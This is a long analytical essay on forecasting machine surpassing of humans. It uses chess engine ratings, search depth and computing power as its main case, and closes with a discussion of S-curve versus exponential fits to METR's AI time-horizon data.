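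One likely cause is the choice of R. The calculation used Deep Thought's rating because it was the highest any program had reached. Among several programs with short records, the one with the highest rating has usually also been somewhat lucky. A rating chosen this way therefore tends to be too high, which makes the forecast too early.

The slope may also have changed. Special hardware had produced much of the progress of the 1980s, and anyone who extends a line through those years assumes that equally large gains will continue. If Deep Blue equaled Kasparov in May 1997, with a rating of 2800, the best machine had gained about 30 points a year since the start of 1989, half the rate of the six years before 1989.

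### How errors in the inputs move the date

Write v for the closing speed s − g, and N for the number of years between today and the crossing, so N = (H − R) / v. If the estimates of H, R and s are off by small amounts ΔH, ΔR and Δs, the date moves by approximately

ΔT = (ΔH − ΔR − N·Δs) / v

Errors in the two ratings count once. An error in the slope counts N times, because it repeats every year until the crossing. If the three errors are independent, they combine as the square root of a sum of squares:

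σ_T = √(σ_H² + σ_R² + N²·σ_s²) / v

Here each σ is a standard error, the typical size of the error in that quantity.

A rating error of 100 points therefore moves the forecast date by 100 / v years, where v is the closing speed in points per year. That is 1.7 years at a closing speed of 59, 2.7 years at 37.6 and 3.1 years at 32.6.

An error of that size was quite possible in 1989. At the draw rate of the Kasparov–Deep Blue games, a performance rating against equal opposition has a standard error of about 53 points after 25 games and about 100 after seven. More games did not always help, because a one-sided score doesn't show how many points separate the players. In 1989 Deep Thought lost both games of an exhibition match against Kasparov, and in December it beat David Levy 4–0.

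Mixing rating pools can add a further error. The US and Swedish scales differ by about 150 points, which corresponds to four years at the long-run slope. A forecaster who took R from one scale and H from the other could therefore be wrong by four years, apart from any error due to chance.

Well-informed people at the time disagreed about R. The magazine De Programmatica Ipsum quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who in 1989 put chess machines a little below 2300 and Kasparov above 2700. If we round these to 2300 and 2700, the gap is 400 points instead of 248. The long-run slope then puts the crossing in 1999, and the recent slope of 59 points a year puts it in 1995. But a rating of 2300 would also mean that programs had gained only 100 points since 1983, or 17 points a year. At that rate, the crossing comes in 2013.

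The Penrose example breaks the assumption that the errors are independent. When a forecaster calculates the slope from R itself, an R that is too high makes the gap too small and the slope too steep, and both mistakes bring the date forward. The effect is large when the baseline is short. With 2200 in 1983 as the starting point and no rise in the human top:

- R = 2452 gives a slope of 42 and a crossing in the spring of 1997.
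- R = 2552 gives a slope of 59 and a crossing in early 1993.
- R = 2652 gives a slope of 75 and a crossing at the end of 1990.

A 100-point difference in a program's rating now shifts the forecast date by two to four years. A forecaster in 1989 could have arrived at the correct year, 1997, just by underrating Deep Thought by 100 points.

If the standard errors in the long-run forecast are 100 points for R, 25 points for H and 10 points a year for the slope, the slope error is multiplied by 6.6 and contributes 66 points. The total standard error is the square root of 100² + 25² + 66², or 122 points, and dividing by 37.6 converts it to 3.3 years. A 95 per cent interval around the second half of 1995 runs from 1989 to the beginning of 2002.

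Even that interval is oversimplified, because the formula for small errors treats early and late misses as equally likely. A slope 10 points higher than expected makes the crossing 1.4 years earlier, while a slope 10 points lower makes it 2.4 years later. This asymmetry grows as the program closes the gap more slowly, and once the margin of error includes a closing speed of zero, the interval has no latest date. A median and a range therefore describe such a forecast better than a date with an equal margin on both sides.

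In Sonas's 2003 analysis, the closing speed was close to zero. He saw no sign that the best humans were losing ground, and a closing speed of zero would make T infinite. But he could hardly have detected a loss from the data. The fourteen games between world-class players and programs in 2002 and early 2003, eight of them drawn, measure the rating difference with a standard error of about 61 points. Two samples of that size taken four years apart would measure the closing speed with a standard error of about 21 points a year, so even a real gain of 30 points a year by programs on the top humans would be less than one and a half standard errors from zero.

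### Russell and Norvig's forecast

The best-known extrapolation of chess ratings is in the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook (1995). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extended the trend and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Kasparov in 1997.

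In their research agenda for forecasting AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues use this example to show how powerful simple trend extrapolation can be. They call it an exception among forecasts of AI progress, most of which had not done well. They suggest that it may have worked because it had a specific target, performance on a widely accepted measure of human skill, while most other forecasters were trying to predict when machine intelligence in general would arrive. That explanation seems right, though incomplete, since the crossing-date formula can't be applied to a target without an H.

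Still, the forecast looked only two years ahead. A line from 1500 in 1965 to 2800 in 1997 rises by about 41 points a year, so in 1995 it would be 81 points short of 2800. That gap is smaller than the usual rating error of 100 points. An error of 10 points a year in the slope would change the predicted rating by only 20 points over two years. The forecast therefore depended mostly on knowing how strong the best machine was in 1995, and it is weak evidence that a straight line works ten or twenty years ahead.

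Whether the forecast was correct also depends on which event it predicted. If it predicted that a program would beat Kasparov in a match, 1997 is exactly right. If it was about ratings, which is what the plot showed, nobody can check it, because Deep Blue never had a reliable rating. Rybka's crossing in 2006 doesn't count against the forecast, because Rybka ran on consumer hardware and the plot followed the best programs on any machine.

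### López-Ortiz's forecast

Two years before the textbook appeared, Alejandro López-Ortiz, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, made a much more cautious forecast from similar facts. Deep Thought was then among the world's top hundred players, as López-Ortiz (1993), in *Computer Chess*, described it, and its developers had claimed after its win over Levy that the world title was three years away. He expected the following:

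- By late 1994, a new version of the machine would be able to beat all but the top ten or fifteen humans.
- Late 1995 was the earliest time for another match with the champion that the machine might win.
- By 1998, it would play at the level of the world's top three.
- In the following decade, it would beat a player of Kasparov's strength, who would probably no longer be champion because humans improve too.
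- By 2022, a computer would beat the world champion, provided nothing major happened on the human side.

The forecast for 1998 was good, since Levy placed Deep Blue among the top four after the 1997 match. The forecast for the title was wrong by 25 years. The two forecasts also fit together poorly, because they put 24 years between reaching the top three and reaching the champion's level. Even if the champion had been 100 points above the third-best player, this implies that programs would close the gap by only 4 points a year, about a tenth of the long-run slope. López-Ortiz had considered human improvement, g, but humans would have had to improve almost as fast as the programs for his date to be right.

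After Deep Blue won, he reviewed his prediction phrase by phrase and gave two reasons for the error. He had believed that nearly all grandmasters' mistakes would be deep and far-reaching, but computer analysis of their games showed that shallow mistakes were more common than he had expected. He also hadn't allowed for the design teams trying harder as they got closer to beating the champion.

Both reasons concern the slope near the top. If the best humans made only errors that take very deep search to find, a program would need far more search to gain the last hundred points, and its progress would slow down just below them. The teams' effort speeds progress up, since a prize within reach attracts money and people. A plot of past ratings shows neither effect, so a forecaster who departs from the straight line near the top needs evidence about how difficult the last stretch is. López-Ortiz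 had only an impression from reading annotated games.

He kept some of his doubts. After the match he wrote that Kasparov would not have lost before 2000 with access to the machine's games against other grandmasters, and that under those conditions a computer might beat the champion between 2000 and 2010. Programs became reliably stronger than top humans in 2005 and 2006, which is within that range. But he already knew the match result when he wrote this, and by then the question had a stricter definition.

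### The straight line on later data

The Swedish list allows a longer test than any single forecast. AI Impacts took the rating of the list's best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumed a linear trend and looked for discontinuities, which are jumps above the earlier trend, measured in years of normal progress. For example, if programs usually gain 50 points a year, a program 200 points above the trend is a discontinuity of four years. AI Impacts found no discontinuities of ten years or more and described progress as very regular apart from a four-year jump in 2008.

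The list's best rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006, or about 58 points a year. At that rate, the threshold for a ten-year discontinuity is a jump of about 580 points, more than twice the gap between Deep Thought and Kasparov in 1989. A series could stay under that threshold and still contain a jump that took a program from International Master level past the world champion in one year. The finding rules out a jump across a quarter of the human range, but it doesn't show that forecast crossing dates are accurate to within two or three years.

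Even a smaller jump in ratings, like the one in 2008, can be hard to interpret. In a 2013 explanation quoted by AI Impacts, its researcher Katja Grace says the Swedish testers had been running all the programs on a 1200 MHz Athlon with 256 megabytes of memory, then moved some of them to a 2.4 GHz Q6600 with 2 gigabytes. At the same time, a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top. We can't separate the effects of the two changes from the timing alone.

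Grace noted that CCRL and another testing group, CEGT, also recorded large jumps at around that time without changing their hardware, so the new engine must have caused part of the gain. Grace also noted that the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points. This was roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the other two, as one would expect if the 120 points came from the new machines. Four years at 58 points a year is about 230 points, so hardware and the engine each contributed about half.

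Consumer computers had been getting faster all along, but the list showed the gain only when the testers bought new ones, so the 120 points from new hardware were several years of ordinary progress recorded late. The other half, from Rybka, was a real improvement in software. A forecaster who fitted a line to the list just before 2008 would have used ratings that were too low for the computers people owned.

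There are two more reasons for caution about the smooth line. AI Impacts took its data from Wikipedia and did not verify them. The Swedish association's 100-point correction in 2000 equals almost two years of progress, so it could have hidden a moderate upward jump that year.

The slope has also changed over the longer run. A line through the list's best ratings of 1984 and 2006 would reach about 3710 in 2020, but the top engine that year had 3558, so after 14 years the engines were more than two and a half years behind the line. They gained an average of 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020 but only 17 a year from 2020 to 2023, which may be a sign of levelling off. The slowdown came too late to affect when engines passed the best human players.

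In 1984 the list was about 570 points behind the strongest machines, which is a delay of about ten years at the slope of 58 points a year. The actual delay between Deep Blue's match and Rybka's rating was nine years. The close agreement is partly luck, since one event was a match and the other a rating, but a forecaster in the 1980s could have estimated the delay from the two starting levels.

### The selection effect

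People now cite Russell and Norvig's forecast because it came true, which makes extrapolation look better than it was. To judge the method, one needs all the forecasts people made with it, including those that are no longer mentioned.

A rough calculation shows how easily someone can name the right year, 1997, by chance. The forecast from 1989 was centred on the second half of 1995, with a standard error of 3.3 years. If errors are normally distributed, a forecaster whose dates scatter this way has about a 10 per cent chance of naming 1997. If ten people make such forecasts independently, the chance that at least one names 1997 is about two in three. That person later seems to have had a precise method, even though all ten used the same one. Real forecasters share data and so aren't independent, but they also differ in their starting points, their values for the human top and their definitions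 of the event, which gives them more ways to arrive at any particular year.

Among the other forecasts, López-Ortiz reports that programmers in 1958 expected a computer champion before the end of the 1960s, and that experts made ten-year forecasts again around 1968 and 1978. The Deep Thought team's three-year forecast ran out in 1992. Most of these forecasts were judgements rather than lines fitted to ratings, so they provide little direct evidence about the formula. They do show that forecasters had named many other years before one of them named 1997. López-Ortiz was also selective, but he collected forecasts that had failed, because he was writing about a history of overconfidence.

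Forecasters can also underestimate machines when they read a trend, as Sonas did in 2003. *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, says he believed that computers would never consistently beat the best humans. Sonas wrote, more cautiously, that the group of 200 players who were holding their own against computers might shrink to the top 100 or the top 50, though not inevitably. His reading failed within two years, even though he had collected far more games than a textbook plot would need.

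A fairer test of extrapolation would fix the procedure before seeing its results and apply it to every starting year. For chess, the procedure could start from the best program's rating at the beginning of each year, extend it at the slope of the previous ten years, and record the date when it reaches the best human's current rating. Ratings from before the 1980s are too sparse to do this properly for the strongest machines. The table for 1989 is a small version of this test for one year, and none of its dates is later than mid-1995.

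## Extrapolating from search depth and computing power

A line through past ratings doesn't explain why programs improve. A forecaster who knows the cause can also use information about it, such as the speed of a planned machine. In chess, the main candidate was computing speed. A forecast based on speed starts with an estimate of how many rating points a program gains from a faster machine. The forecaster then predicts how fast chess machines will be in each coming year and finds the year when they will be fast enough to reach the top of the human scale.

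Write G for the points gained per tenfold increase in speed, and h for the number of tenfold increases per year. Better software may add another a points a year even on an unchanged computer. The program's slope is then

s = G × h + a

and it goes into the crossing-date formula like any other slope. A doubling is 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so computers that double in speed every 18 months have h = 0.20.

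Chess programmers usually measured the gain per ply. With alpha-beta search, each extra ply takes about six times as much work, so a tenfold increase in speed adds 1 / log10(6) = 1.29 plies. A gain of 200 points per ply therefore corresponds to a G of about 257.

### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson, who built Belle, measured the gain per ply in the late 1970s by having the program play an otherwise identical copy that searched one ply deeper, then converting the score to rating points. In five matches of twenty games, at depths from three to eight plies, the deeper copy's lead averaged 246 points, a lead that corresponds to scoring about 80 per cent. This agreed with the computer scientist Monroe Newborn's rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, Newborn's rule gives about 250 points per ply.

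In a second experiment, Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon matched versions of Belle searching at every depth from four to nine plies against each other, for a total of 300 games. Each extra ply added 217 points on average, but the gains were smaller at greater depths. Newborn's rule held only up to about six plies. Regan describes a steady gain of about 200 points per ply at shallow depths and diminishing returns beyond depth 7.

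A forecaster needed to know whether this flattening was real, because a machine of championship strength would have to search well beyond nine plies. Twenty games between two versions were too few to tell. If the deeper version scores 76 per cent and no game is drawn, the rating difference has a standard error of about 90 points, nearly half the gain. Heinz, in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, later played 17,150 games at depths from five to twelve plies, with at least 1,050 in each match. This reduced the standard error to 12 points or less, and Heinz could show diminishing returns with 95 per cent confidence, but only after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov.

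### Why self-play exaggerates

Searching deeper helps a program more against a copy of itself than against a person. Sonas's explanation of the drift in the Swedish list applies here too. The two copies also share an evaluation function, so neither can exploit the other's misjudgements. A grandmaster can steer towards positions that the program misjudges, where one extra ply may not help. When the grandmaster blunders, the shallower search may already be deep enough to punish the mistake.

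Recent engines allow a rough check on how much self-play inflates rating gains. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which match new versions against old ones, version 13 (2021) is 631 points stronger than version 3 (2013). On CCRL's list, where both versions play many different engines, the difference is 379 points, about 40 per cent less, even without human opponents. The same discount would reduce the estimate of 200 points per ply to 120. Sonas estimated yearly progress at 30 points against humans and 70 on the list, and applying that ratio instead would give 86 points per ply. A forecaster in 1990 had neither number, but could have known that any correction would lower the estimate.

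### Berliner against Hsu

In 1990 the two Carnegie Mellon groups published opposite forecasts. The optimistic one came from Feng-hsiung Hsu and the other designers of Deep Thought, most of whom had since moved to IBM. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) described their planned successor to Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second and had performed at a rating above 2600 since reaching that speed. Hsu was designing a chip more than three times as fast as the whole machine, and the new system would combine 1,000 of these chips. The team expected this to increase the speed by at least another factor of 300, though not the full 1,000. The new system would then examine more than a billion positions a second, enough to search 14 or 15 plies in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines.

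Hsu and colleagues expected this machine to play at 3400. The figure can be reconstructed from the increase in speed. Going from 750,000 positions a second to a billion is a factor of 1,333, enough to search about four plies deeper if each ply takes six times as much computation. At 200 points per ply, that adds 800 points to the starting rating of 2600. The 200 points came from the record of the 1970s, when ratings had risen almost linearly with search depth, and the projection was conditional on that relation continuing. Hsu and colleagues thought that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger to Kasparov, and that with other planned improvements it would beat him, perhaps as soon as 1992.

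Hans Berliner, the builder of Hitech, and his colleagues were sceptical. They had played 1,056 games at depths from four to nine plies, using Hitech and a version called Lotech that had less chess knowledge in its evaluation. Hitech gained an average of 195 points per ply and Lotech 232. They warned that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the gain, and that a few extra plies could not make up for a gap in knowledge. In a passage that Regan quotes, they concluded that searching deeper with the same knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess."

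The two groups therefore agreed that each extra ply added about 200 points within the range that anyone had tested. They disagreed about what would happen beyond nine plies, where Hsu's team extended the straight line and Berliner's team expected it to fail. Berliner was also warning about small increases in depth, while Hsu was planning a thousandfold increase in speed in a single step.

Neither kind of evidence was well suited to the question. Berliner's games isolated the effect of depth, but they were played between related programs. Hsu's relation used ratings from real competition, but the software of 1970s programs also improved over the decade, so some of the 200 points per ply may not have come from depth. In Hsu's favour, Deep Thought was already the strongest machine even though its designers thought the best commercial machines evaluated positions better. This was some evidence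 that speed could compensate for missing knowledge.

Kasparov told the team that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to prepare for the weaknesses of machines. In the exhibition match of October 1989, Deep Thought used six processors and searched more than two million positions a second. At 200 rating points per ply, the extra speed was worth about 110 points over its usual strength. That would still have left it nearly 200 points behind Kasparov, so its loss of both games was consistent with both the extrapolation from speed and Kasparov's view.

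### Deep Blue and Moravec's chart

Deep Blue arrived later and slower than planned. In 1997 it had 480 chess chips (Hippke, 2020, *Measuring hardware overhang*) and examined 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the target. This was 267 times Deep Thought's speed, enough to search 3.1 plies deeper. At 200 points per ply, its rating should have been about 3220.

The figure of 3400 should be compared with a human rating on the same scale. Hsu and colleagues described it as 500 points above Kasparov's record, which puts the record at 2900, although his FIDE rating was about 2800. They were presumably using the US scale, on which Deep Thought had earned its official rating of 2552. A forecaster who compared Deep Thought's 2552 with Kasparov's FIDE rating would have underestimated the gap by about 100 points.

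If Deep Blue was Kasparov's equal, it played at 2900 on the US scale, 500 points below the projection. Its lower speed explains about 180 of those points. The other 320 imply that speed helped less than projected, and that 3.1 plies added 300 points, or just under 100 per ply. This makes G about 124 points per tenfold increase in speed, less than half of what the team had assumed in 1990. By 1995 the team was already using a more cautious figure of 200 to plan Deep Blue. The match result can't quite rule out that Deep Blue was 300 points stronger than Kasparov, in which case the original rule was nearly right.

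Regan places Deep Blue between the two projections of 1990. Deep Blue is a poor test of Berliner's conclusion, though, which was about adding depth without adding knowledge. IBM's team added both, and tuned the machine's scoring with the help of grandmasters. Still, the abstract was proved wrong within seven years if it is read as a forecast about chess machines in general.

The shortfall also shows up in Moravec's chart of chess ratings, which appeared in *Robot* and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). By Moravec's account, the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-million-fold over the forty years in which ratings rose from 800 to just over 2700. That is about 270 rating points per tenfold increase. As Regan reads the chart, the machines lie on a nearly straight line up to Deep Thought II, an intermediate machine rated near 2700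 at 11 plies. Deep Blue is well below the line, rated between 2700 and 2750 at 13 plies.

At 200 points per ply, two more plies should have raised Deep Blue's rating to about 3100. Moravec's rating for Deep Blue is debatable, since it is lower than that of Kasparov, whom the machine had just beaten. But even a rating of 2800 would be 300 points below the extrapolation. A forecaster who relied on this extrapolation in 1994 would have expected a much easier win.

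### Separating hardware from software

The largest collection of data on this question is by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who gathered ratings and computing power for programs from 1957 to 2019. Up to 2006 they used games against humans, and after that games between engines at the world computer championship. They found:

- Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year.
- Computing power, measured in positions per second, grew by 38 per cent a year, or h = 0.14.
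- A tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more rating points, with a standard error of 16.
- In the 31 programs with both figures, differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in ratings.

It is tempting to conclude that hardware produced 88 per cent of the progress and software the other 12. The data can't show this, because software improved during the same decades. Suppose that a tenfold increase in speed is really worth only 120 points. Computing power growing by 0.14 tenfold increases a year then adds 17 points a year. If better software adds another 17, ratings rise by 34 points a year, and a line fitted to rating against speed has a slope of 34 / 0.14, or about 242. The fit would be just as close as if hardware had done everything. In general, when hardware and software both improve steadily, the slope of such a line is not G but

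G + a / h

and no amount of precision in the fit will separate the two terms.

Neil Thompson and colleagues give two arguments for a causal reading. Engineers in these fields run experiments in which more computing power improves results, and sponsors would not have paid so much for large machines if the machines had not helped. Both are good reasons to believe that G is above zero, but they don't show that it is 242. Thompson and colleagues credit computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it, which is a more careful conclusion than the percentage suggests.

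If hardware and software keep improving at their old relative rates, the combined slope gives the right forecast even though it mixes the two causes. It fails when someone builds a much faster machine all at once. At 38 per cent a year, a 267-fold increase in speed takes 17 years, so the combined slope includes 17 years of better software. Deep Blue's designers achieved that increase in a little over eight years. The fitted line gives a rating of about 2500 at Deep Thought's speed, close to its official rating, but almost 3090 at Deep Blue's. Deep Blue's apparent shortfall may be partly due to software improvements that nobody had yet had time to make. Diminishing returns to search depth would have the same effect, and one machine isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

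### Modern engines on old computers

Experiments can separate the causes by changing the software while holding the speed fixed. Regan cites one in which a recent engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. Hippke took Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, and reduced its thinking time until it examined only as many positions as an older computer could have. At the speed of an ordinary 1997 PC, it still had a rating of about 3000. Hippke estimated that it would drop to Kasparov's level on a 486 PC sold in 1994.

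A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke moved the date to 1997 after matching the old computers by how fast they ran Stockfish. Contemporary PC engines reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so better software would have brought that level forward by roughly nine years using the 1997 date, or twelve using the earlier estimate.

The earlier date fits the measurements better. Stockfish 8 needed about 83,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2850. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace behind the reference rating, that is about 3,700 positions per second. The second post lists a 1989 PC that searches 1,000 positions per second and a 1995 PC that searches 6,200, which suggests a date around 1993. The engine would need a 1997 PC only if it had about one second per move. These dates are rough because old machines had little memory and a rating of 2850 among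 engines may not equal Kasparov's 2850.

The same test shows that G is not a constant. Hippke halved the thinking time again and again and had neighbouring versions play each other. Converted to points per tenfold increase, the results are:

| Positions examined per move | Change in rating | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 17,100 | 1903 to 2439 | 890 |
| 17,100 to 136,500 | 2439 to 2977 | 600 |
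| 136,500 to 1.09 million | 2977 to 3205 | 250 |
| 1.09 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 80 |

These are self-play results, so the larger values are probably too high, but a tenfold fall in G is far more than self-play bias can explain. G falls faster for some engines than for others. Houdini 3, in a similar test, gained 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 points at around one million.

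Programmers write chess engines for the computers of their own time, so some of what looks like better software is adaptation to bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano therefore proposed that anyone testing a new engine on an old computer also test an old engine on a new one, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the two tests.

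Hippke ran Rebel 6, a mid-1990s engine rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, on a modern processor with about 200 times as much computation. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, it drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it 941 points behind, at about 2689. The faster hardware had therefore added about 274 points, or 119 per tenfold increase in computation. Stockfish on the modern machine was 1,215 points stronger than Rebel on the Pentium, so hardware alone accounted for 23 per cent of the difference.

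Hardware accounts for a larger share when the calculation starts from the new engine. When Stockfish 8's computing power is cut by the same factor of 200, its rating falls by about 440 points, which would be 36 per cent of that distance. The comparison is loose because Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 13 are different engines and self-play inflates the 440-point figure. But the result fits Christiano's suspicion that the newer engine makes better use of a fast computer.

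The tests show that the computers people owned in the mid-1990s were powerful enough to play at champion level with modern software. They don't show that anyone could have written Stockfish in 1994. Its developers choose between versions by playing thousands of fast games, and modern programmers set the weights in the evaluation by massive testing, which takes computing power that nobody had then. Some of the progress in software therefore came from better hardware.

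### From Deep Thought to the human top

A hardware forecast made at the start of 1989 could have put Deep Thought at 2600 and Kasparov at about 2900 on the same US scale, a gap of 300 points. Deep Thought's official rating was 2552, but that included games from before August 1988, when it reached 750,000 positions a second. The forecast needs a rating that matches that speed.

With 200 points per ply, G is 257 and the machine needs 300 / 257 = 1.17 tenfold increases in speed, a factor of about 15, which brings it to 11 million positions a second. Moravec estimates that computer performance doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A forecaster in 1989 would have used 18 months. A factor of 15 takes 3.9 doublings, or 5.8 years, so the crossing comes in late 1994.

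Other values of G and of the doubling time give other dates, here with no allowance for better software or for improvement by humans:

| Gain per tenfold increase | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257 points (200 per ply) | Late 1992 | Late 1994 | Late 1996 |
| 200 points (the Deep Blue team's figure of 1995) | End of 1993 | Mid-1996 | End of 1998 |
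| 120 points (suggested by Rebel and Deep Blue) | Early 1997 | Mid-2001 | Mid-2005 |

The starting rating is another source of uncertainty. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, reports that Deep Thought's rating over 25 consecutive games was above 2650 on the US scale. Starting from that rating would move the late 1994 forecast about a year earlier.

The middle cell, mid-1996, is within a year of the match because the errors in its two inputs nearly cancel. The speed of the best chess machine doubled about once a year between Deep Thought and Deep Blue, rather than every 18 months, because IBM paid for hundreds of special chips. The gain from speed was probably closer to 120 points than to 200.

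Counting gains from software separately changes the bottom row most. With a G of 120 and a doubling time of 18 months, hardware adds 24 points a year. Including the 17 points a year from software in the earlier example would move the date from 2001 to the spring of 1996. But nobody in 1989 had measured the two contributions separately, and a forecaster who used 200 points per ply and then added 17 points a year for software would have counted some of the software gains twice.

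General growth in computing was also the wrong basis for forecasting this machine. Hsu planned a thousandfold increase in speed, so any G above 100 would close the gap, and the uncertainty about points per ply hardly affected the date. It was still uncertain when the chips would be ready. The team gave 1992 as the earliest year, and the machine that won in 1997 ran at a fifth of the planned speed.

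## Estimating where a scale stops

The crossing-date formula includes the human top, H, but not the ceiling of the measure, which is the highest value the scale can show for any player, human or machine. A forecaster can leave the ceiling out only when it is far above H, as it was in chess. The leading engines are now rated between 3600 and 3800 on the main lists, at least 700 points above Carlsen's record, so the nearly straight line of program ratings could pass through H without bending.

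On a test marked out of 100, the best human score may be close to the maximum. Suppose the best human scores 95 and a program has risen from 55 to 65 in the past year. Extending that trend in a straight line puts the program at 95 in three years and at an impossible 105 in four. Progress has to slow at some point, and if it starts slowing at 80, the program will take much longer than three years to reach 95.

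Forecasters in the 1980s had some evidence that chess could be played better than the best humans played it. In 1978 Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a king and queen against a king and rook. Belle defended, using a table of perfect play for those four pieces. As Regan tells it, the side with the rook can hold out for at most 31 moves, and the rules allow 50. Browne failed at his first attempt. After long study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move. If a grandmaster was that far from perfect play with four pieces, humans were probably at least as far from it with 32, though the episode doesn't show how large the gap was in rating points.

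### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

A natural idea is to fit a logistic curve to the record so far and read off the level where it flattens. The trouble is that early data contain almost no information about that level. Let u = e^(kt) be a quantity that grows exponentially without limit at rate k. A logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling L is then

y = u / (1 + u/L)

While u is small compared with L, the denominator is close to 1 and y is nearly equal to u, whatever L is. Here are two curves with the same k and ceilings of 1 and 2:

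| Unlimited growth, u | Curve with ceiling 1 | Curve with ceiling 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.64 |

In the first row the curves differ by less than 3 per cent, which few measurements of skill could detect. In the second row the lower curve has covered a fifth of its range, and the gap is still only 11 per cent. The difference becomes obvious when the lower curve is about halfway to its ceiling.

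The forecast date depends heavily on this tiny early difference. Suppose the human top is 0.9 and the program is now in the second row. To reach the human top, u has to double 2.7 more times if the ceiling is 2, and 5.2 more times if the ceiling is 1. If the ceiling is 0.85, the program never reaches it. With one doubling a year, the first two forecasts are two and a half years apart, and a forecaster would have to tell 0.20 from 0.22 to choose between them.

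*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data sometimes contain no information about the ceiling at all. The paper models the growth rate of y as k × y × D(y), where D is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, L. In a logistic curve, D = 1 − y/L, so damping begins immediately and slightly affects the early data. But if D stays at 1 until y is halfway to the ceiling, growth up to that point is purely exponential, and even unlimited perfect measurements of it would not reveal L. Fitting a logistic curve to those measurements would still produce an estimate of L, but that estimate would come from the assumed shape of the curve.

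Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation in which growth did follow a logistic curve, with a true ceiling of 1. They fitted the curve to five noisy points, the last of them 27 per cent of the way to the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average improved to 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because it assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value. They warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger.

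Biologists have the same problem when they estimate a population's carrying capacity, the limit towards which it grows. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the carrying capacity when the data cover only the early and middle part of the growth. The growth rate and the starting population are much easier to estimate from the same data.

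Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, fits tend to put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, close to the present, and the ceiling at about twice the present level. Forecasts of peak oil have repeatedly placed the peak a few years ahead while production kept rising. A forecast made in July 2020 put total COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the real count was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues therefore recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early.

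The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so "twice the present level" has no meaning, and anyone fitting an S-curve to chess ratings has to estimate the bottom of the curve as well as the top. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so the record up to 1989 was compatible with almost any ceiling well above Deep Thought's rating of 2552.

### S-curves and exponentials in AI data

A current dispute about AI depends on this point. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by their time horizon. Its staff record how long human professionals take to complete a set of software tasks, run each AI system on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since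 2019. An exponential curve accounted for at least 96 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon.

The paper's appendix considers a logistic curve but does not fit one, on the grounds that with only twelve frontier systems the extra parameters would probably fit noise. It adds that without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

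Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of fifteen leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, five months before the last system in their data. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, where the longest horizons dominate, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm, where every doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

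Sandberg and colleagues would also expect a fit to a curve that is still rising to put the inflection point just before the end of the data. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of twice the June 2025 horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's (2026) table for an enlarged set of tasks, so the implied ceiling was no higher than about seven hours. The single S-curve failed as a forecast within months, when METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026.

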